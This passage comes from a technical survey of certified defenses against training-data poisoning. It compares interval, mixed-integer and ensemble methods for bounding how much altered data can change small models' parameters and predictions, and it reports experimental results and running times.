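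Unlike an interval product, the envelope keeps c connected to a and b. In the running example with no altered copy, replacing every product with its envelope gives a linear program. It bounds the new v by [0.515, 0.684], while the true range is [0.515, 0.683] and ordinary interval arithmetic gives [0.461, 0.741]. The linear program is almost as tight as the exact encoding here and very fast to solve, but this example has only two parameters, narrow ranges and no neuron that could switch off.

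The envelope is exact when one factor is at either end of its range. It is therefore exact for a product with a binary variable, as long as that variable is restricted to 0 or 1.

### Four versions of the program

Sosnin and colleagues relax the products, the binary variables, both or neither, which gives four versions. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) replaces the products with envelopes and keeps the binary variables. A quadratically constrained program (QCP) keeps the products and lets the binary variables take fractional values. A linear program (LP) relaxes both and is solvable in polynomial time.

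The next table gives the size of each version, apart from constant factors, for K layers of m neurons, batches of b examples and T training steps. The dataset has N examples with d features each.

| Version | Binary variables | Continuous variables | Quadratic constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIQCP | mKbT + N | m²KT + mKbT + Nd | m²KT + mKbT |
| MILP | mKbT + N | m²KbT + Nd | 0 |
| QCP | 0 | m²KT + mKbT + Nd | m²KT + mKbT |
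| LP | 0 | m²KbT + Nd | 0 |

Removing the products makes the program larger, because each product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every example. For two layers of 20 neurons, a batch of 100 and one step, the number of continuous variables (excluding the data) rises from about 4,800 to about 80,000.

Letting the binary variables take fractional values also changes the attack. An attacker who may flip one label can now flip ten labels by a tenth each. The total amount of poisoning stays the same, but the attacker can spread it over more examples.

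### How interval bounds enter the program

Both M and the envelopes require ranges for the intermediate quantities. Sosnin and colleagues compute these ranges with interval arithmetic before the solver starts. If the interval for a neuron's input is [l, u], the third big-M constraint can use −l in place of M, and the fourth can use u. If the interval does not contain zero, the neuron needs no binary variable.

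The ranges must be sound, since an M that is too small would exclude real training runs. Ranges that are too wide do not change the exact optimum, but they weaken the relaxation and so slow the solver down. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−1, 2]. If the constants are 1 and 2 and r can take fractional values, the upper limit is z ≤ 2(a + 1)/3, the same line that CROWN uses. At a = 0 this allows an output of 2/3, whereas M = 100 in both constraints allows 50.

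The relaxation also makes backpropagation less precise, because backpropagation uses r as the slope. For an input of 1, the true slope is 1, but the relaxed program allows any slope from 0.5 to 1 with the tight constants and from 0.01 to 1 with M = 100.

If the program covers many training steps, the ranges for later steps come from intervals that have been widening since the first step. One remedy is optimization-based bound tightening, which minimizes and maximizes an intermediate quantity in a smaller or relaxed program and uses the two results as that quantity's new range. This takes two more solves per quantity.

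### One exact program per step: *MIBP-Cert*

Lorenz and colleagues first released *MIBP-Cert* in December 2024 under the title *BiCert*. For a model with p parameters, their method solves 2p optimization programs at each training step to find the minimum and maximum of each parameter. The programs all share the same constraints, which cover the attack, the forward and backward passes, and the update. The next step uses only the resulting lower and upper bounds on each parameter.

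The first step of the worked example shows that a tighter intermediate bound does not always help. The exact program reduces the upper limit on the output from 2 to 0, but it gives the same six intervals for the updated weights as interval arithmetic. The looser output range makes a zero gradient look possible, but the attacker can produce one anyway by setting both features to zero.

By default the attacker may alter every training example. The constraints can also describe ordinary data errors, and Lorenz and colleagues applied them this way to a health survey of 714 adults over 50. A person's answer to a question with several options becomes a group of binary variables that sum to 1, so a missing answer can stand for any valid one. The method proved that missing answers about mental health could not change the prediction of how often a person visits a doctor for 70 of the 71 people in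 the test set. The number was 68 when the program covered missing answers to all questions, and 65 when people might have rated their mental health one level too high. *FullCert* cannot express constraints like these.

Lorenz and colleagues also compared certified accuracy with that of *FullCert* on small datasets. Their networks had two layers with 20 neurons per layer.

| Dataset | Allowed change ε | *FullCert* | *MIBP-Cert* |
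|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three classes | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The advantage is clearest for larger changes, where intervals can widen more. On two moons at ε = 0.01, the *FullCert* results also varied far more between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for the other method. The Iris test sets contain only 25 flowers, so the difference for three classes is one flower.

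*MIBP-Cert* scores slightly lower than *FullCert* at the smallest ε on two moons. Tighter bounds cannot certify fewer predictions for the same training run, so the runs must have differed. Lorenz and colleagues took the *FullCert* figures for this dataset from their earlier paper, and differences in training could also explain part of the gap at larger ε.

On two moons, one pass over the data took 19 seconds at ε = 0.0001, compared with 0.014 seconds for *FullCert*. Running time rises quickly with network size. At ε = 0.01, the first pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. A stronger attack leaves more neurons undecided, so the solver has more branches to explore. With batches of 100, it explored 116 branches in the first two steps at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

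### Several steps in one program

Sosnin and colleagues put several steps into one optimization problem to test how much precision the box loses between steps. They trained a linear classifier with hinge loss on 128 points from the half-moons dataset. The features included powers and products of the coordinates up to degree three, which gave the model 10 parameters. Training took 14 steps (seven passes over two batches of 64), and the attacker could flip one label.

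They divided the run into windows of equal length, though the last was sometimes shorter, and passed a box from each window to the next. The table gives the sum of the widths of the ten parameter intervals at the end of training, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

| Steps per window | Intervals | LP | QCP | MILP | MIQCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2) | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
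| 3 | – | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 | – | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Bounding each step exactly narrows the bounds by a factor of 1.7, from 339.7 to 198.5. Keeping the links between steps narrows them by a further factor of 13, to 15.3. Sosnin and colleagues checked the final result by retraining the model for every possible label flip. For each of the 20 limits, at least one retrained model reached it.

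Two kinds of links between steps contribute to the factor of 13. The 14-step program carries forward both how the parameters vary together and which label the attacker flipped. With one step per window, the attacker can flip a different label in every batch, making 14 separate choices instead of one. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

Relaxing the binary variables loosens the bounds much more here than relaxing the products does. Even over all 14 steps, the LP and QCP bounds are wider than the one-step MIQCP bound. In the running example, by contrast, an LP was almost exact. Here the features are known and the model is linear, so every product contains a label or a hinge variable, both of which are binary. The envelopes of such products are exact, so MILP should give the same bounds as MIQCP. But the published widths mostly differ by a few per cent. Solver time limits could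 explain the difference for the longer windows but not for single steps, where the whole computation took less time than the limit for one program.

That time limit was one hour per program, and it probably affected the middle rows. Seven-step windows gave wider bounds than five-step windows, although they keep more links. The 14-step MIQCP was much faster, at 54 minutes for all 20 limits, probably because it starts from a single known point. Once the solver chooses which label to flip, arithmetic determines everything else. When there are several windows, the later ones start from a box, so the solver must also search over ten continuous starting values.

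This problem does not need a solver, because there are only 129 possible datasets, including the original, and training a 10-parameter model on each is very fast. The experiment is a useful test of tightness because the true answer is available for comparison.

Windows can also overlap. For example, a five-step window that bounds the parameters after step 10 starts from the box after step 5, and the next window can start from the box after step 6. Overlapping windows keep more of the links between steps but require more solves.

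### Polytopes instead of boxes

In the half-moons experiment, the region where the box certified predictions was slightly smaller than the region where no label flip changed them. Each limit was exact, but the corners of the box combined limits from different attacks.

A polytope can cut off some of these corners. The solver maximizes a weighted sum of the parameters, such as θ₁ + θ₂, in place of a single parameter. Each maximum c gives one flat face, and together the faces describe the set

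{ θ : Aθ ≤ c },

where each row of A holds the weights for one face. Unlike a zonotope, this set need not be symmetric. Each face costs one more solve. For ten parameters, a box needs 20 solves, and bounding the sum and the difference of every pair adds 180. Sosnin and colleagues describe this option but used boxes in the comparison above.

### Including the test set

The box becomes unnecessary if the program also contains the final predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, the entire training run and the evaluation on test data as one MIQCP. A binary variable for each test example records the predicted class, and the solver maximizes the number of errors. Every feasible solution is then a real attack, and any dual bound certifies an upper limit on the errors an attack can cause. If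 a solution reaches that limit, it is provably a worst-case attack.

Two of the paper's formulas need correction. The gradient of the hinge loss should be −(2y − 1)r, not −2yr. The formula for the number of test errors gives the number of correct predictions instead.

Sosnin and colleagues add three techniques to make the program easier to solve:

- **A shared range for test outputs.** Tightening the range of every test output separately would take two hard programs per test example. They introduce one artificial input that can stand for any test example, so two programs give a range that is valid for all of them.
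- **Separate variables for substituted examples.** If any training example could be replaced, every example would need ranges wide enough for arbitrary data. They keep the original examples with their narrow ranges and add n artificial ones with wide ranges. Binary variables then replace original gradients with artificial ones in the update.
- **Local search.** A separate program takes the best attack so far, swaps a few poisoned and clean examples, and retrains many models in parallel on a graphics processor. Any stronger attack it finds goes back to the solver.

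In tests on 80 flowers from the Iris dataset with eight arbitrary substitutions, narrower ranges made the dual bound improve faster but hardly helped find better attacks. Local search found strong attacks quickly and substantially reduced the time needed to prove an attack optimal.

All the models were linear, and each program had a time limit of one hour. On a half-moons dataset with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver proved optimality only for up to five flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues note that exhaustive retraining is feasible up to about four flips, so the solver extended the exact result by roughly one flip. There are about 4 million ways to flip at most four of 100 labels, and about 79 million to flip at most five. With six or more flips, the solver still gave a sound bound.

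Exhaustive retraining is impossible when the attacker can choose from a continuous range. On a diabetes dataset with 320 patients, the solver found the shifts to 50 real-valued labels, each of at most 0.5, that maximized the average loss during training. The attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Earlier methods that bound the parameters step by step certified a test accuracy of 0% in all these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each altered example has a large influence. The exact encoding is therefore most useful where interval bounds are weakest, but so far it works only for models small enough for a solver to handle.

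## What the bounds certify on trained models

After the last training step, the parameter intervals form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. To certify a prediction, a program runs one more forward pass on the test input, using these intervals in place of fixed weights, and gets an interval for each class's logit. If the lower limit for one class is above the upper limit for every other class, every model in the box predicts that class.

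Sosnin and colleagues certify a prediction as stable if every model in the box agrees with the nominal model, and as correct if they also agree with the true label. Only predictions certified as correct count towards certified accuracy. Stability matters more when people withdraw their data, because a stable prediction would not change if the model were retrained without up to n of the examples.

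For regression, the largest squared error occurs at the endpoint of the output interval farther from the label. In the running example, one step with an altered copy put v in [0.457, 0.746] and w in [0.925, 1.180]. The output on x = 1 therefore lies in [0.423, 0.880] and the squared error in [0.014, 0.333], compared with an error of 0.137 for the nominal model.

### Precision lost after training

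Bounding each logit separately can lose information that bounding their difference keeps. Suppose a hidden value in [1, 2] feeds two logits, with a weight in [0.9, 1.1] for the first and [0.5, 0.7] for the second. The logits lie in [0.9, 2.2] and [0.5, 1.4], which overlap, so these intervals don't prove which logit is larger. But the difference between the logits is the difference between the weights times the hidden value, which lies in [0.2, 0.6] · [1, 2] = [0.2, 1.2]. This interval is entirely positive, so the first logit is always larger.

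Certifying each input separately can also understate the accuracy that the bounds guarantee. Suppose a classifier adds an uncertain bias in [−0.1, 0.1] to every score and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. A positive test example scores 0.05 and a negative one scores −0.05 before the bias is added. A bias of −0.1 misclassifies the first and a bias of 0.1 misclassifies the second, so neither prediction can be certified and certified accuracy is 0%. But no single bias misclassifies both, so every model in this range is at least 50% accurate. A collective certificate, which considers all test examples together, can prove this but requires more computation. Sosnin and colleagues use separate certificates in their experiments.

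### A trigger at test time

In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the test input. The final forward pass must therefore cover a box of inputs as well as the box of parameters, as the forward pass on a poisoned training example does. The bounds hold for any trigger within the allowed change, even if its form is unknown.

Suppose the model in the running example predicts the positive class when its output exceeds 0.4. Without a trigger, the lower limit of 0.423 certifies the prediction on x = 1. If the attacker can also move x by 0.1 at test time, the output interval widens to [0.380, 0.968] and the bounds no longer certify the prediction.

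### Electricity consumption

Sosnin and colleagues first tested their interval method on the household electricity data. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons for one pass over the data, in batches of 10,000. They computed upper and lower bounds on the test set's mean squared error as training progressed.

As expected, increasing n, ε or ν loosened the bounds. The bounds remained informative even at n = 10,000, where the attacker could alter every record in every batch. A guarantee was still possible because each change was limited.

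With the attack fixed at n = 100 and ε = 0.01 and the labels clean, wider and deeper networks had looser error bounds. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also loosened the bounds, which is consistent with how the parameter intervals grow.

### Fine-tuning on suspect data

The retinal experiment asks a practical question: is it safe to train on new data that may contain poison? The dataset, OCTMNIST, contains 97,477 small scans, and the task is to tell normal retinas from abnormal ones. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image.)

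Sosnin and colleagues first trained the network without the rarest disease class, drusen (deposits under the retina). They used a robust training method to make the model less sensitive to small pixel changes. They then fine-tuned only the dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half showing drusen, and let the attacker alter only the drusen scans.

The pre-trained model's accuracy is a natural benchmark. As long as certified accuracy stays above it, fine-tuning is provably better than ignoring the suspect data. Certified accuracy fell to this level at these points:

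- **Altered features.** About 500 scans per batch, with changes of more than 0.02 per pixel.
- **Flipped labels.** About 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans in it.

An attacker who could replace both features and labels arbitrarily reduced the guarantee faster.

The 20% applies to each batch. A certificate for the whole fine-tuning set covers only 600 altered scans out of 7,754 with drusen, or about 8%. The earlier paper also describes the batches inconsistently. The 20% fits the main text, which says that each batch was split evenly between old and new data, but an appendix says that only 30% was new, in which case 600 scans would be a third of the new scans.

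The backdoor results were much weaker. Even without poisoning, test-time changes of 0.009 per pixel pushed certified accuracy below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is just over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. The final forward pass therefore limits certified accuracy, however tightly the training steps are bounded. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using tighter verification methods at test time, where they are more practical because they have to cover only one forward pass instead of a whole training run.

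The largest model is PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from camera images. It has four groups of convolutional filters (24, 36, 48 and 64) and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five driving videos, then fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting. The attacker could shift the steering-angle labels but not the images.

Fine-tuning improved the nominal predictions on the sixth video. The guaranteed error rose with the number of altered labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on the size of each shift. One illustration allowed shifts of 0.01 in 300 labels per batch of 10,000. The experiment shows that the method can run on a model of realistic design, but most of the network stayed fixed and no images were poisoned.

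### Small changes to every example

In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter every training input slightly and the test input by the same amount. They trained three-layer networks on two datasets, starting from random parameters:

| Dataset | Training examples | Allowed change ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 1,000 | 0.001 | 75% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 9,831 | 0.0001 | 60% |

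The second result is modest, since a model that always predicted the same digit would score about 50% under any attack. The allowed change is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, roughly 40 times the allowed change, so an attacker who has to supply ordinary image files could not make any of the changes this certificate covers.

The method quickly fails as the changes get larger. With two-layer networks on two moons, average certified accuracy was 36.7% at ε = 0.1, worse than a constant prediction would achieve.

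Lorenz and colleagues also pre-trained some networks on 100 clean examples before certified training. Better pre-trained models reached higher final certified accuracy but improved less with further training. For models that started near the optimum, certified accuracy stayed at about the pre-trained level. This fits their convergence analysis, since a run that starts closer to the optimum needs fewer steps and its intervals have less time to widen.

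Two smaller tests on the two-moons dataset, both with ε = 0.01, varied batch size and network width. Batch size made almost no difference, as expected when the attacker can alter every example. Certified accuracy was 72.5% with batches of 50 and 70.5% with batches of 1,000. Networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 neurons per layer reached certified accuracies of 71.5%, 72.5%, 79% and 63%. Lorenz and colleagues see an optimum at a moderate size, beyond which over-approximation outweighs the benefits of a larger model. But results at this ε vary so much between random seeds that the peak could be chance.

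### Bounds against actual attacks

A certificate gives an upper limit on the damage, and an actual attack gives a lower limit on what is possible. Sosnin and colleagues compared the two on their own models, using three attacks:

- **Steering the parameters.** At every step on the electricity data, the attack picked 2,000 random examples from the batch and changed each feature by up to 0.02. It chose the changes by gradient methods to push two selected parameters in a given direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, well inside the computed boxes.
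- **Hiding one record.** The attack replaced random examples with copies of a target record that had random labels, so that the network would not learn the true label. A second version used copies with the true label, to test the lower bound on the error. Neither version reached the bounds.
- **Flipping labels.** The attack relabelled random drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed above the certified limit.

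These results are consistent with soundness. A single run outside the bounds would have revealed an error in the method or the program. They say less about tightness. Let A be the damage from the strongest attack tried, W the worst damage that any allowed attack could do, and B the bound. The gap is

B − A = (B − W) + (W − A).

The first part is over-approximation and the second is the weakness of the attack. Without knowing W, nobody can tell how much each contributes.

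Both parts are probably large here. All three attacks chose their examples at random, while a stronger attacker would choose the most influential examples and plan across several steps. In the small half-moons experiment, where exhaustive retraining supplied W, the interval bounds were about 22 times as wide as the exact ones. For the larger models, better attacks would raise A and tighter bounds would lower B, and either would narrow the range in which W can lie.

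### Measured running times

In Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, computing the bounds made training steps take 2.1 times as long on the electricity data and 9.6 times as long on the retinal scans, despite their claim that the slowdown is generally less than a factor of two.

The overhead was larger still for Lorenz and colleagues, although they used only intervals. Training for 100 epochs on two moons took 7.6 seconds instead of 0.5, about 15 times as long. One epoch on the 1s and 7s took 2 seconds instead of 0.38. They attribute the slowdown to their software library, which is less optimized than PyTorch's standard training code.

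The times are for one attack strength. A different n, ε or ν leads to a different parameter box, so plotting certified accuracy against n requires one bounded training run per point.

### Training regimes that give useful certificates

The experiments share some unusual settings:

| Task | What training changes | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Network with 50 hidden neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
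| Digits with flipped labels | Linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | Dense layers only | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles | Dense layers only | 10,000 | 2 |
| Two moons | Three-layer network | 100 | up to 100 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Three-layer network | 100 | up to 100 |

The first four rows are from Sosnin and colleagues, and the last two are from Lorenz and colleagues. In the first four, large batches dilute the altered examples and keep the number of steps small. The digit classifier trains on the whole dataset at once, so three passes take only three gradient steps. The learning rate also falls quickly. For steering angles, the first reduction cuts it to one eleventh of its initial value, so the parameters change most at the start.

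Lorenz and colleagues take many more steps, but they let the attacker change each feature so little that the intervals start out extremely narrow. Neither group obtained strong guarantees against substantial changes to the data for a network trained from scratch over many steps.

Training only the last layers helps because the earlier weights are known exactly. If the images are clean, the values that enter the dense layers are also known exactly, and the bounds behave as they would for a much shallower network. However, the certificate assumes that the pre-training data was clean, so it does not cover a backdoor planted in that data. It suits an organization that trusts its existing model and wants to add data from a less reliable source.

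### Comparison with smoothing and ensembles

The digits experiment compares the interval method with two other certified approaches. It uses all ten digits, and the attacker can only flip labels. Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear model on images they had compressed from 784 pixels to 32 features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. The attacker cannot influence the compression because it depends only on the images, which the attacker cannot change.

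The first competitor is randomized smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to label flips in 2020. It predicts the class that results most often across many random relabellings of the training data. If the majority is large enough, a few deliberate flips cannot change the prediction. This version works only for linear models. Interval bounds gave higher certified accuracy for small numbers of flips, but smoothing did better for larger numbers.

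The second is Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi, also from 2020. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and the method can certify a prediction without following any training step. Each flip reduces the winning class's lead by at most two votes. If that class has 1,800 votes and the runner-up has 700, the lead is 1,100 and the prediction is safe against 549 flips.

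With 3,000 models, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger certificates than the interval method at every number of flips tested. Training took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the interval bounds, and the ensemble used 3,000 times as much memory as a single model. However, one set of votes gives the certificates for every attack size. The comparison is imperfect because Sosnin and colleagues used a linear model but took the competitors' curves from the original papers, where each ensemble member was larger.

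Sosnin and colleagues reply that an ensemble is a new learning algorithm designed to resist poisoning, whereas their method analyses a single model trained in the ordinary way. They add that ensembles may need thousands of times more data, because each member learns only from its own part, and that partitioning cannot handle test-time triggers.

The first point is the strongest, because replacing an existing training procedure with 3,000 models does not show how sensitive that procedure is. In practice, though, the procedure has to suit the bounds, which means few steps, very large batches and, for a substitution adversary, clipped gradients. The argument about data is less convincing for digits, where the ensemble still did better even though each of its 3,000 models had only about 20 labelled images. Plain partitioning does not cover triggers, but a related ensemble method called BagFlip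 does.

Lorenz and colleagues compared their results with BagFlip, which trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data. BagFlip's guarantees cover an attacker who changes a few features or labels by any amount, and they hold only with high probability. Each method worked against its own kind of attack but not against the other's.

Ensembles and parameter bounds can also be combined. In *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the attack that changes the most predictions across a batch of test examples. These collective certificates covered up to 14% more test examples than separate certificates for the same kind of ensemble. The program can also account for each member's robustness. If interval bounds show that one altered example cannot change a member's vote, the attacker has to alter at least two to change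 it.

Ooi explored this combination with Abstract Gradient Training. Splitting the data into more parts gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but it also leaves fewer examples in each part, and interval bounds are loosest when each altered example makes up a large share of the batch. With 20 images per part, a single altered image is 5% of that part's data.
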